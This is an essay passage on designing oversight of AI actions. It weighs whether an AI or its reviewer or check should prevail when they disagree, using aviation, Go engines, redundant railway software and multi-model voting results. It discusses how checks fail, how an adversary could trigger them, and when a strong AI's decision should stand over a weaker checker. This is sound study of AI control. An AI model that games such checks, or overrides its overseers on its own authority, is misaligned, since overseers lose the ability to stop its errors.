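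A reviewer whose approval is only a formality may still be blamed when something goes wrong. Such a reviewer differs from a professional such as a surgeon, who is responsible for an operation and could have done it differently. Before a company holds a reviewer responsible, it should be able to show that the reviewer could have recognised the harmful action and stopped it.

Investigators can read a rule-based safeguard and see exactly why it allowed an action, which they can't do with a tired reviewer's memory or a neural network that learned to imitate a reviewer.

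### Who has the last word

Someone must decide beforehand whether the player or the check prevails when they disagree. Nobody had made this clear at Überlingen, where two aircraft collided.

The best argument for trusting the AI over a reviewer is that the AI is usually right. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful errors. If a reviewer objects to 90 of the errors and 5% of the 9,900 good actions (495), the AI is right in 495 of the 585 disagreements, or 85%. A reviewer with the last word might have blocked AlphaGo's unconventional 37th move against Lee Sedol. The check can also go wrong. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a system less reliable, because it adds components that can fail. An opponent who learned what triggers the check could set it off on purpose.

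The best argument for the check is that some errors do far more harm than others, so being right more often isn't enough. If each of the 585 stops counts as 1 point of harm and each harmful error as 100, the stops add 585 points and prevent 9,000. The player's confidence is also a poor reason to let it proceed. If KataGo could overrule a check whenever its forecast was high, the check would fail during ring attacks, when it was most needed.

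These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly a reason not to let a weaker checker choose a replacement action, while the second is a reason to let it stop the original action.

Some safety systems handle disagreements between programs without determining which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, controlled by two separately written programs. If the programs gave different results, the signals turned red. The Airbus A310 also used two programs to control some of the moving surfaces on its wings. If their outputs differed too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land using backup procedures.

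The Colombian law results show why stopping can work better than voting. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a system that stopped whenever the 15 disagreed would let through wrong answers on at most 1.6%, compared with 9.5% for the best model alone. However, 15 models would often disagree, so people would have to deal with many stops.

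This solution requires a safe way to stop, which an aircraft on a collision course doesn't have. In such cases, designers have to decide in advance whether the machine or the human takes priority, and it makes sense to choose the one with better information about that particular danger. For this reason, aviation gave TCAS priority over the controller for imminent collisions.

Choosing between the player's judgment and the checker's is hardest when the player is far better than any available checker and stopping is also dangerous. The player's decision should then generally stand, and the checker should overrule it only on the kinds of error that the checker has reliably caught in this player before.
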